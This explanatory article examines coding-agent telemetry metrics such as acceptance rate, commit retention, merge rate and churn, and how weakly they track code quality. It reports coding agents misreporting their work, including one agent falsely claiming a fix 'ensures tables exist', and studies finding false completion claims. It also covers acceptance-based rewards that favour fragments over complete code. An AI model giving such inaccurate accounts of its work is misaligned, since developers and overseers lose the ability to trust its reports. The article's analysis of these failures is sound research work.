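# Acceptance rates, code retention and churn as measures of coding agents' work

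## What coding-assistant telemetry records

Coding assistants and coding agents use large language models to write software. An assistant proposes code, often a line or two, which a developer accepts or ignores. An agent edits files and runs commands itself, then reports what it did. Both send usage data (telemetry) while people work with them, and companies combine it with the history of their own code to judge whether the tools are worth having.

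Acceptance rate is the share of a coding agent's proposals, from a single line to a large package of changes, that a person accepts. Commit retention is the share of the code an agent wrote in a session that remains when the developer saves the work to the project's history. Post-merge survival is how long a merged line stays in the project before someone changes or deletes it. Churn is the share of new lines that someone changes or deletes soon after they appear, often within two weeks. All four are passive metrics, meaning that an analyst calculates them from records of ordinary use and nobody has to check whether the work is correct.

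### One task, from request to later change

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose program was failing with errors about missing database tables. The developer asked an agent to fix the step that creates the tables. The agent added calls to a setup routine and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged, and found that it discarded every database command because each chunk of the setup file began with a comment.

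That developer caught the fault within one restart. If the developer had skipped the restart and passed the work on, each step would still have left a record.

Coding-assistant telemetry starts with the user's prompt. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, logs the time and length of every prompt but records the wording only if the customer turns that option on, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation. GitHub, the code-hosting company that sells the Copilot assistant and its agents, counts the prompts each user sends per day. Figures for active users and requests per user come from entries like these.

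When the agent edits a file, Claude Code logs whether the edit was accepted or rejected and counts the lines added and removed. Acceptance rate and "lines accepted" are calculated from these entries. Claude Code also logs whether each tool use succeeded or failed, but success means only that the operation itself worked, so writing a useless routine to disk counts as a success.

When the agent stops, it writes a report of what it did, what it checked and what now works. Claude Code logs the report's length but redacts its text by default. Anthropic lists eight metrics that Claude Code exports, none of which depends on what the report claims: sessions, lines of code, pull requests, commits, cost, tokens, edit decisions and active time.

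The developer may review the code later. Claude Code's active-time count increases while the developer types or reads, which shows that someone was present. Restarting the server exposed the fault, but none of the listed metrics count restarts.

The developer then makes a commit, a saved set of changes that holds the exact lines. An analyst who also has the agent's session log can work out how much of the agent's code the developer kept. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison line by line in *SWE-chat*, for public projects whose developers had agreed to have their sessions logged. Yang and colleagues took their cases from the SWE-chat collection.

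To get the commit into the shared project, the developer or the agent opens a pull request, which is a request to add, or merge, the changes. GitHub reports how many pull requests people and agents open, how many are merged and the median time to merge. Anthropic also matches the added lines in each merged pull request against the output of Claude Code sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. Its dashboard shows the percentage of merged pull requests that contain code from Claude Code.

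Post-merge survival and churn are calculated from the project's history, which records when each line was added and when anyone changed or removed it. Suppose a merged routine fails to create the tables it should, and a colleague who is tired of the errors creates them by hand. The errors stop, but the routine is still faulty, and its survival figure keeps improving as long as nobody changes it. It is now a latent defect, a fault in the code that nobody has yet noticed, and it will cause trouble the next time someone sets up a new server.

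### Three meanings of output quality

Calling an agent's output good can mean that the code does what the developer asked for, that the agent's report of its work is true, or that the code holds up later. The same piece of work can meet some of these standards and not others.

In the database case, the code did not do the job and the report was false. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent did the work but misreported it. It added four to-do files to a list of six and announced that the total had risen to 14 instead of 10. An agent can also fail at the task but report truthfully, for example by writing "the tables are still missing and I have not found out why", which at least tells the developer where to start.

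Code that works now, and that the agent describes truthfully, may still not be durable. Suppose a corrected setup routine splits the file into commands at every semicolon. It creates the current tables, and the agent truthfully says so, but it breaks when someone adds a command with a semicolon inside quoted text. Developers worry about faults like this. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, reports a survey of 21 experienced users. Their most common concern, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. The sample is small, and the survey measures worry rather than bugs.

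Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 coding agents' work reports (37%), counting a claim as unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or did not support it. The sample comes from developers on public projects who chose to log their sessions, so the figure may not apply to a company's private code. A false completion claim is an unfaithful claim that a task is finished, working or tested when it is not. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and tune other agents. The records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This evidence is limited, but it suggests that an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success.

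### What the metrics count

To find out any of these things, someone has to run the code, compare it with the request, or check the report against the log. Yang and colleagues had one author review each sampled report alongside the preceding conversation and tool records, and a second author verify the result. Passive metrics count what a person did with the code without any such checking, and the database case shows how little those counts can establish.

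| Metric | The action behind it | The database case, if nobody restarts the server |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Someone let the edit go ahead, or had approved such edits in advance | The edits count as accepted |
| Commit retention | The developer kept the lines when saving | The whole routine counts as kept |
| Share of pull requests merged | Someone agreed to add the change | The change counts as merged |
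| Post-merge survival | Nobody has changed the lines yet | The routine survives until someone traces the fault |
| Churn | Someone changed or deleted the lines soon afterwards | Zero, unless someone finds the fault in time |

Every entry in the right-hand column would be the same if the routine worked.

Vendors draw conclusions about quality from such actions. GitHub tells customers that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions shows that the suggestions are "relevant and useful", and it suggests using the trend in acceptance to judge whether developers trust the tool. It is reasonable to guess from an acceptance that the developer liked the suggestion at that moment, but this doesn't establish that the code is good. An acceptance can be weak evidence even of the developer's opinion, because Copilot's count includes clicks on the Copy button, after which the developer may paste the code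 anywhere or not at all.

### Why companies use them anyway

The main attraction of telemetry is that it takes little effort to collect. The tool records the data automatically, while every manual audit takes hours of skilled work. In *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), published by LeadDev for engineering managers, Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog says that acceptance rate is "easy to instrument" and that early on any signal is better than none.

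GitHub also makes each day's figures available within two days and breaks them down by user and organization, so a manager can see a whole department without choosing whom to study. When an active user's editor fails to send data, GitHub uses signals from its own servers to count that user, but it cannot fill in their line counts. Line counts are also missing for people with older versions of the editor or its Copilot extension.

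Sabrina Farmer, chief technology officer of GitLab, told LeadDev that buyers wanted a measure for comparing tools, and that acceptance rate was that measure. Comparison over time matters just as much to a company deciding whether to renew a contract, and vendors encourage it. Anthropic suggests tracking merged pull requests per user as adoption grows, to help judge whether the tool is worth the investment. GitHub takes the average number of pull requests that engaged users merge, divides it by the average for light users, and presents the result as a multiplier. If engaged users average 20 a month and light users average 10, the multiplier is 2. But developers who already merged more may be the ones who took up the tool, and the multiplier cannot separate that from the tool's effect.

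Comparisons over time are valid only if the counting rules stay the same. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* page warns that definitions may change. In July 2026, Copilot's command-line tool began to report suggested lines, a field that had always read zero, and newer versions stopped counting some edits twice, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026). A chart that includes that month can jump even if no developer changed how they work. Claude Code's counting rules have also changed. Before a recent version, it logged certain failed permission requests as rejections by the user, and it now logs them as automatic decisions.

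A company can still reasonably rely on these metrics to find out whether anyone uses the tool it pays for, and telemetry provides them at almost no cost. Problems arise when the company also uses them to judge quality.

### What "accepting" means when an agent works alone

Acceptance rate dates from tools that suggested a line or two at a time. The developer saw the whole suggestion within the surrounding code and pressed a key to accept it. Developers could accept carelessly, but each suggestion was short enough to read in a few seconds.

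GitHub says its agent does not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, because it edits many files in turn without asking the user to accept each change. The sample record on the same page has 345 code-generation events by the agent, 2,342 lines added, 947 deleted and no acceptances. Dividing acceptances by generations would give an acceptance rate of zero, even though the code is already in the files.

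Claude Code logs an accept or a reject for each edit, which records whether the agent was permitted to make the change. This decision comes before the edit takes effect and before anyone can test the result, and often no person makes it. According to Anthropic, a user who approves one edit can, in the same click, allow further edits for the rest of the session, and the log then shows an accept for each of them with a note that the decision was automatic. Project settings and company policy can produce the same entry. Analysts who know to look for the note can use it to separate people's decisions from automatic ones.

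Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, interprets this as a sign that approval can become a habit, and announces automatic approval as the default on several plans. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't show that users are careless, but it leaves very little variation for a metric to measure. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, adds that experienced users move toward automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Users may now exercise some of their judgment by interrupting the agent instead of by deciding what to accept, and an acceptance rate doesn't count interruptions.

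An accepted line is also less likely than before to end up in the finished code. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells engineering analytics, notes that an engineer could accept 200 lines from the agent while making a 10-line pull request.

When developers review an agent's work, they increasingly do so after it has finished. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) valued this review but admitted to giving the work less scrutiny when they let agents run freely. They said they grew distant from code they had not written, and there was so much of it that even simple faults were hard to trace. Two said they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

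Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of the sessions they studied. Such sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over half in recent months. The developers, who were early adopters working on public projects, kept a larger share of the agent's lines in these sessions than when they wrote part of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues could not tell from the logs whether the agent's code was better in these sessions or the developers were checking it less closely.

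The database repair has the same ambiguity. A commit is decent evidence that the code works if the developer first restarted the server and saw the tables. If the developer only read the agent's claim that the code "ensures tables exist", the commit adds no evidence to that claim. Both commits look the same in the telemetry. Interpreting any passive metric therefore requires knowing when a person's action carries information about quality.

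## Acceptance rates: how they are calculated and what they predict

An acceptance rate is the number of proposals people accepted divided by the number the tool showed them. The analyst has to decide what counts as shown, what counts as accepted and which unit to count in. Depending on those decisions, the same records can give a rate of 10% or 50%.

### Choices inside the formula

Code-completion tools never show many of the suggestions they generate, often because the developer has typed something else before the suggestion is ready. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the code editors of the software company JetBrains, 31% of generated suggestions are shown, and users accept 31% of those. The acceptance rate is therefore 31% if it is calculated from suggestions shown, or about 10% if it is calculated from suggestions generated.

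Some suggestions disappear before anyone could read them. According to Sourcegraph's *Cody metrics*, the company counts a suggestion from its assistant Cody as shown only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds or the user accepted it. This rule can raise the acceptance rate but never lower it, because it removes only suggestions that nobody accepted.

Suppose a tool shows 1,000 suggestions in a week and developers accept 300 of them. The acceptance rate is 30%. If 400 of the other 700 appeared only briefly, an analyst who excludes them divides 300 by 600 and gets 50%. A second analyst keeps all 1,000 suggestions but counts characters. If the suggestions contain 60,000 characters and the accepted ones contain 6,000, the rate is 10%.

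All three figures are correct. The 30% is the share of displays that ended in acceptance, and the 50% is the same share among suggestions the developer had time to consider. The 10% is the share of the tool's text that developers accepted, which is so low because they mostly accepted short suggestions, averaging 20 characters, and passed over longer ones, averaging 77.

The result also depends on how developers' rates are combined. A pooled rate mostly reflects the heaviest users. If one developer accepts 180 of 900 suggestions and another accepts 60 of 100, the team's pooled rate is 24%, but the average of their individual rates (20% and 60%) is 40%.

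These decisions aren't always clear from a published acceptance rate. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 21.4% for 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, but the paper's counts of 33,523 acceptances and 168,807 displays give 19.9%. The researchers presumably left some displays out of the denominator, but a reader can't tell which ones from the percentage alone.

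### Current definitions from four vendors

GitHub calculates the acceptance rate for inline suggestions by dividing the number accepted by the number shown. For chat, it counts each separate block of code in an answer as one generation and each use of a built-in accept button as one acceptance. A developer who receives four alternative blocks and accepts only the best one therefore has an acceptance rate of 25%, despite getting what they wanted.

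A rate calculated from GitHub's line counts can be misleading, because "lines suggested" excludes agent edits and "lines added" includes them. If Copilot suggests 1,000 lines, the developer accepts 300 and an agent adds another 2,000, dividing lines added by lines suggested gives 230%.

The dashboard for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses two units. According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*, it counts completions from the Tab feature by the suggestion, however many lines each one changes, and agent edits by the amount of code. Dawny33 (2025), a user of Cursor's forum, added Tab suggestions to lines of code and found that most developers in the organization had apparently accepted more than Cursor had suggested. Mixed units don't explain every such case. Another user's bug report, *Analytics is broken, more lines accepted than suggested*, describes an export with no suggested lines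 and 6,667 accepted ones.

Anthropic calculates Claude Code's acceptance rate as the percentage of edits that users accept, so a one-word correction and a new 500-line file count equally. It is unclear from the dashboard's definition whether automatically approved edits count, so a company that wants to know how often people approved changes should calculate the rate from Claude Code's detailed logs.

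JetBrains counts accepted lines, and when a line counts as accepted depends on the agent. According to JetBrains' *AI activity and impact*, every line that Junie (JetBrains' own agent) or OpenAI's Codex adds or deletes counts as accepted as soon as the agent makes the change. JetBrains subtracts lines only if the user clicks one of several rollback buttons. With Claude Agent, lines count once the user accepts them.

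| Tool | Unit | When it counts as accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, inline suggestions | Suggestions | The user accepts the suggestion |
| Cursor Tab | Suggestions of any length | The user accepts the suggestion |
| Cursor's agent | Amount of code | The user accepts the change |
| Claude Code | Decisions about edits | The user approves the edit |
| JetBrains, suggestions in the editor | Lines | The user inserts the line, or part of it |
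| JetBrains with Junie or Codex | Lines added plus lines deleted | The agent makes the change and the user doesn't roll it back |
| JetBrains with Claude Agent | Lines added plus lines deleted | The user accepts the change |

Suppose Junie writes 400 lines and the developer deletes 300 of them by hand the next morning. The acceptance rate under JetBrains' rules is still 100%, because nobody clicked a rollback button. JetBrains nevertheless describes the overall rate as an indication of "general quality, relevance, and trust".

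These differences rule out most comparisons between vendors. If a company replaces one tool with another and its acceptance rate rises from 30% to 80%, the new tool's definition of acceptance may explain the whole change.

### Acceptance and perceived productivity

Early evidence that acceptance rate reflects something developers care about came from GitHub. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot in their everyday programming. They matched 2,047 responses to about four weeks of usage data.

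Respondents rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the others covered satisfaction, performance, collaboration and efficiency. Ziegler and colleagues averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity and compared it with each usage measure.

Acceptance rate correlated best with the score, at 0.24. Several persistence measures tracked whether accepted code was still there, unchanged or mostly unchanged, after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes or ten minutes. These all correlated less well, and the longer intervals generally did worse than the shorter ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that accepted code soon becomes part of the program, so developers stop associating later changes with Copilot. The longest interval was only ten minutes, so the result doesn't show whether code kept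 at commit is a better measure.

A correlation of 1 would mean that acceptance rate and the survey score rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation of 0.24 gives 0.058, so acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in the scores. If both measures follow a normal distribution, then in a randomly chosen pair of developers, the one with the higher acceptance rate will feel more productive about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

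The correlation is highly statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to have produced it, but with about 2,000 respondents even a weak correlation can easily be significant. Ziegler and colleagues note "considerable unexplained variance" and recommend the rate for coarse monitoring. De Moor and colleagues were later less careful, citing the same study as showing that acceptance "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity.

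The survey also measured only what developers thought, not whether the accepted code was correct or how long the work took. The matched sample includes about 12% of the people GitHub emailed, and developers who enjoyed using Copilot may have been more willing to answer.

Some of the variation in acceptance comes from the people using the tool. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions in 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects with a record of accepting them, and to follow longer gaps since the previous suggestion. Jiang and colleagues used features of this kind to predict a developer's decision before the suggestion appeared. Their predictions were 92% accurate on a dataset balanced between acceptances and rejections.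 The most useful predictors included the version of the code editor and the developer's past acceptance rate.

Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing when it appears. Mozannar and colleagues used data from an earlier study in which 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding those labels to a predictive model raised its accuracy from 62% to 84%. Ordinary telemetry doesn't include these labels, so when a developer ignores a suggestion, an analyst can't tell whether it was bad or came at a bad moment.

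A manager who compares two teams' acceptance rates is partly comparing their habits. One team may have a higher rate because its members accept suggestions more readily, and that rate may fall when a skeptical developer joins, even if the suggestions stay the same.

### Perceived and measured speed

The GitHub survey doesn't show whether developers who feel more productive actually are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested this for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or prohibit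 AI use. When the developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues also collected Cursor's own data for 13 of the developers, who accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. They treat this as a sign of low reliability, although a rate just under 44% would look good on a vendor's dashboard next to the 27% in the GitHub study. The tools differ and the units probably do too, so the two figures don't show which tool was better.

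The acceptance rate left out much of the work involved in using AI. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the labeled screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. An acceptance count might show a few rejections for one developer who spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away and writing the code himself.

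The trial doesn't directly contradict the 0.24 correlation. If every developer overestimated the benefit by the same amount, those who felt most helped could still be the ones AI helped most, and acceptance rate might still roughly rank developers by how much they benefited. But a company wants to know whether the tool saves time at all, and these developers got that wrong. METR (2025), an account of how the organization communicates its findings, describes "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

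The slowdown is now an old result. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. For developers who returned from the first trial, METR estimates that AI reduced task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

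METR calls this evidence unreliable because the people who expected the most help from AI were the hardest to study. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Lower pay may also have discouraged some people. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw estimates suggest. Some participants reported very large gains, but the first trial is a reason to be wary of such self-reports.

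### Approved edits and merged pull requests

When an agent edits files, the nearest equivalent to accepting a suggestion is approving an edit, which often happens automatically. Under JetBrains' rule for Junie and Codex, a user's silence also counts as approval. Rates based on edits therefore tend toward 100% as developers give agents more freedom, regardless of the quality of the code.

A company can avoid some of these problems by defining the acceptance rate as the share of an agent's pull requests that someone merges. Merging is more deliberate than approving an edit, and it happens after the agent has finished the work.

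The merge rate depends on which pull requests are counted. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests, of which people merge 60, close 15 and leave 25 open. The merge rate is 60% of those opened, or 80% of those decided. Some developers throw away an agent's failed attempts before opening a pull request, which raises the rate further because those attempts are never counted.

Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced AIDev, a public dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents, in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). They found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, even though the agents' changes were structurally simpler. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years. At that pace, human reviewers can easily become the bottleneck.

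*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) compares merged and unmerged pull requests in a set of about 33,000 from coding agents. Changes to documentation and to the systems that build and test software were the most likely to be merged, while bug fixes and performance improvements were the least likely. An agent's overall rate therefore depends heavily on the work people give it. Suppose projects merge 80% of an agent's documentation changes and 40% of its bug fixes. If 90% of its pull requests are documentation changes and the rest are bug fixes, its overall rate is 76%. If those proportions are reversed, the rate is 44%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of work.

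The same study examined 600 pull requests by hand to find out why people had not merged them. Some were duplicates or added features nobody wanted, and others had received no meaningful attention from a reviewer. A low merge rate can therefore mean that nobody looked at the work. Correct code can also go unmerged. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got a task's core function right but left out documentation or tests that the project required.

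A merge shows that someone with permission added the code. How much it shows about the code's quality depends on how the code was reviewed. In the METR trial, another developer typically reviewed each pull request, and Becker and colleagues say that merged changes in those projects rarely contain mistakes, so a merge there is good evidence of quality. In a small project, the developer who ran the agent may merge the change alone after reading only the agent's summary. Companies can also have Copilot review pull requests automatically, so an agent's code may be merged after an AI review with little human attention.

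A company that reports merge rates should at least record who merged each change, whether anyone else reviewed it and whether automated tests ran. Time to merge also gives some evidence of review. Nobody can properly review a 900-line change in the one minute between its opening and its merge, unless they read it earlier while the agent was working. If the company has none of this information, the rate is best described as the share of an agent's work that entered the project. Post-merge survival separately measures what happens to AIDev code after a merge.

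Counts of merged code need the same caution. Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity at METR, discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the older code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The volume of merged code doesn't measure quality or concision, and AI may affect how many lines a task takes. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, even though they were slower.

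### When acceptance becomes a target

Acceptance is a weak measure even when nobody is trying to influence it, and vendors make it easy to turn into a competition. Cursor's leaderboard, which everyone on the team can see, ranks people by figures that include accepted Tab completions and accepted agent lines. Anthropic shows managers the top ten contributors by pull requests or lines of code, and its *Claude Code Analytics API* provides acceptance and rejection rates to companies that want to build their own dashboards.

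An employee can move up such a table by accepting every suggestion and deleting the bad ones afterwards. Cursor still counts the accepted completions, and Claude Code's total of accepted lines doesn't subtract later deletions. With Junie, the employee can remove unwanted code by hand instead of using the rollback buttons. An employee can also merge more pull requests by splitting one change into three. Many people may not do this, but a company that ties bonuses to the figures gives them a reason to.

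Developers can raise the acceptance rate without meaning to mislead anyone. If they know that the company watches it, they may accept suggestions they doubt, or stop rejecting an agent's edits because rejections look like resistance to the tool. The rate then rises, and managers conclude that developers trust the tool more.

Vendors can also raise the rate by hiding suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict which Copilot suggestions programmers would reject and tested it on past data. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. They estimate that hiding suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate in the test data from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect the second figure to be too high.

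A simple count gives a lower figure. Without the filter, programmers accept 225 of 1,000 suggestions, or 22.5%. The filter hides 529 suggestions, including about 46 that they would have accepted, which leaves 179 acceptances out of 471, or 38%. The rate still rises by more than two-thirds, although the assistant writes the same code as before and programmers miss about 46 suggestions they wanted. They also avoid about 483 they did not want, which may well be worth the loss, but we can't determine that from the acceptance rate alone.

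The problem is worse when a system uses acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. If each line of a five-line suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole suggestion has a 59% chance. A system designed to maximize acceptance should therefore offer only the first line. The developer then has to read and accept five suggestions to get what one could have provided.

Mozannar and colleagues tested for this effect with 164 Python problems that came with correct solutions. They cut each solution off at every possible point and scored the resulting fragments with a model trained on Copilot acceptances. The complete solution would usually have been the best choice. But when the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 of the problems. In at least 40, it was just the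 first token, which might be only the word "return".

That experiment was limited because the model had learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown, which may have been mostly short, and no developers used the resulting system. It still shows how a reward based on acceptance can favor fragments over finished code, even when every fragment comes from a correct answer.

Vendors already train on this kind of feedback. In an account cited by De Moor and colleagues, Cursor says it continually improves its Tab model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, using live acceptances and rejections. The effect depends on how the vendor sets the reward. Suppose an acceptance earns 2 points, a rejection loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above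 one-third. The model therefore learns to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely, which most developers would welcome. But if a fragment earns the same reward as a complete function, training still favours fragments. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the accepted code works.

### Tuning suggestions and spotting faults

The strongest case for acceptance rate is in deciding when to interrupt a developer. Mozannar and colleagues set this out as a comparison of expected times. Let v be the time needed to read a suggestion and t the time spent waiting for it. Let w be the time needed to write the code by hand and e the time needed to edit the suggestion after accepting it. Assume that a developer who rejects a suggestion then takes as long to write the code as if it had never appeared. Without the suggestion, the work takes w. With it, the expected time is v + t + p × e + (1 − p) × w.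 Showing the suggestion therefore saves time only if

p > (v + t) / (w − e)

If reading takes 3 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing takes 20 and editing takes 4, the threshold is (3 + 1) / (20 − 4), or 25%. The tool should hide any suggestion with a lower chance of acceptance. Telemetry can provide a good estimate of that chance, but Mozannar and colleagues had little success predicting reading time, and they expected editing and writing time to be even harder to predict. In practice, a vendor has to choose a threshold and test it.

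De Moor and colleagues gave some JetBrains users a filter that hid suggestions they were likely to reject, and compared them with users who had no filter. Acceptance rates were higher with the filter, by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin in relative terms. Explicit cancellations, such as pressing the escape key, also fell, though the fall was statistically significant only for Java. This suggests that the filter removed some annoying interruptions.

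The same tests show why a vendor shouldn't tune for acceptance alone. JetBrains' main quality measure, the share of all typed code that completion provides, fell by 10% to 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, but each group had only 62 to 151 users, and all the estimates were negative. Acceptance rate is useful here because the vendor compares similar users over the same period and also tracks how much code those users get from the tool.

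The rate is also good for detecting sudden faults. GitHub says a drop may indicate a configuration problem or less relevant suggestions, and advises customers to check their editor and extension versions. If a team's rate has stayed close to 30% for months and falls to 12% the morning after an update, something has probably broken, and the company can see this in telemetry long before a quarterly survey. This works even though the rate is a weak measure of quality, because the company is comparing it only with the team's own recent rates.

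Comparing acceptance rates over time to detect faults works best between similar periods, since Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance varied with the time of day and the day of the week. If the rate changes unexpectedly, the company should first check that the vendor has not changed its definition. Breaking the rate down by programming language and editor version can then help locate the fault. This method depends on people deciding what to accept, so for sessions with automatic approval the company needs to watch failed tests and user interruptions instead.

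## How much agent-written code reaches the commit

A developer who deletes or reworks an edit after accepting it leaves the acceptance rate unchanged but lowers commit retention.

The calculation needs a log of every edit the agent made and the commit that followed. The SWE-chat dataset has both. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford first released it in April 2026 and had more than tripled its size by September. They compare it with ten other datasets of agents' work, none of which separates the agent's lines from the developer's.

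### Replaying a session

The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire.io. The tool saves a transcript of each session and links it to a commit. Baumann and colleagues start with the files as they stood at the previous commit and replay the agent's edits in order. After each edit, they compare the file with the version just before it, line by line, and tag any new line as the agent's. At the end they compare the result with the committed files and count how many of the agent's lines are still there. From these counts they calculate two rates:

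Coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

Code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines present when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines in total but overwrites 200 of them, leaving 800. The developer keeps 600 of those. Coding efficiency is 600 / 1,000, or 60%, and the code survival rate is 600 / 800, or 75%.

The two rates can differ a lot depending on who makes the corrections. Say the agent writes 1,000 lines and the developer dislikes 400 of them. If the developer deletes those 400 by hand, both rates are 60%. If the developer has the agent replace them with 400 new lines and commits the result, the agent has written 1,400 lines and 1,000 of them reach the commit. Coding efficiency is then 71%, but the survival rate is 100%. The second case is common, because agents typically overwrite their own code after the user has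 objected to it. As developers leave more of the corrections to the agent, the survival rate will tend to rise even if they are no happier with the first attempt.

Coding efficiency can penalize good practice, though. An agent looking for a bug may add 30 lines that print intermediate values, find the fault and then remove the lines. This lowers coding efficiency but doesn't change the survival rate. A company that can calculate one rate can calculate the other from the same log, and it should report both.

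A slightly altered line also counts as lost in both rates. If the developer renames a variable that appears in 40 of the agent's lines, all 40 count as lost. The replay can also go wrong when the developer and the agent edit the same file at the same time, because the transcript may no longer match the file.

### What SWE-chat found

The September release has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. In a quarter of sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code or debugging. Baumann and colleagues therefore leave these sessions out of the retention figures. They divide the rest into "vibe coding", where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and collaborative sessions, where the agent and the developer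 both contributed.

| | All | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Code survival rate | 65.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Share of the agent's lines that it overwrote itself | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Share of the agent's lines that the developer deleted | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Developers overwrote the remaining lines, a little under 3% overall. They deleted about eleven times as many of the agent's lines as they rewrote by hand, so they mostly left unwanted code out of the commit instead of repairing it.

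Coding efficiency measures lines and is a poor guide to time or money. Vibe coding had the higher efficiency but cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 in collaborative sessions, and took 10.7 minutes per 100 lines, compared with 5.5. This comparison favors collaborative work because it divides the costs by all committed lines, including those the developer typed. For example, if an agent writes 100 lines for $3 and the developer adds 200 more, the cost falls from $3 to $1 per 100 lines.

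### Better output or less scrutiny?

Baumann and colleagues found that coding efficiency was 9.1 percentage points higher in vibe coding than in collaborative sessions. They leave open whether this was because the agent's output was better or because developers checked it less closely.

About five of the nine points come from developers deleting less, and another three from agents overwriting less of their own work. Developers may delete less because there is less wrong with the code or because they don't look at it. Agents may overwrite less because their first attempts are right more often or because nobody complains.

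In the same sessions, users pushed back about as often when vibe coding as otherwise, so they were not simply approving everything. But a security scanner flagged more problems per line in vibe-coded commits, which suggests that the code was not better in every respect. A user can have a misplaced button fixed and still commit insecure code that they never read.

Some of the gap may also come from how the sessions are grouped. A session counts as vibe coding only if the developer wrote hardly any of the committed code. When a developer replaces 5% of the agent's code with their own, the agent's efficiency falls and the session moves into the collaborative group. The vibe coding group therefore excludes some of the sessions in which developers found something to fix. Deleting code without replacing it doesn't move a session into the collaborative group, so the grouping probably can't account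 for the whole gap.

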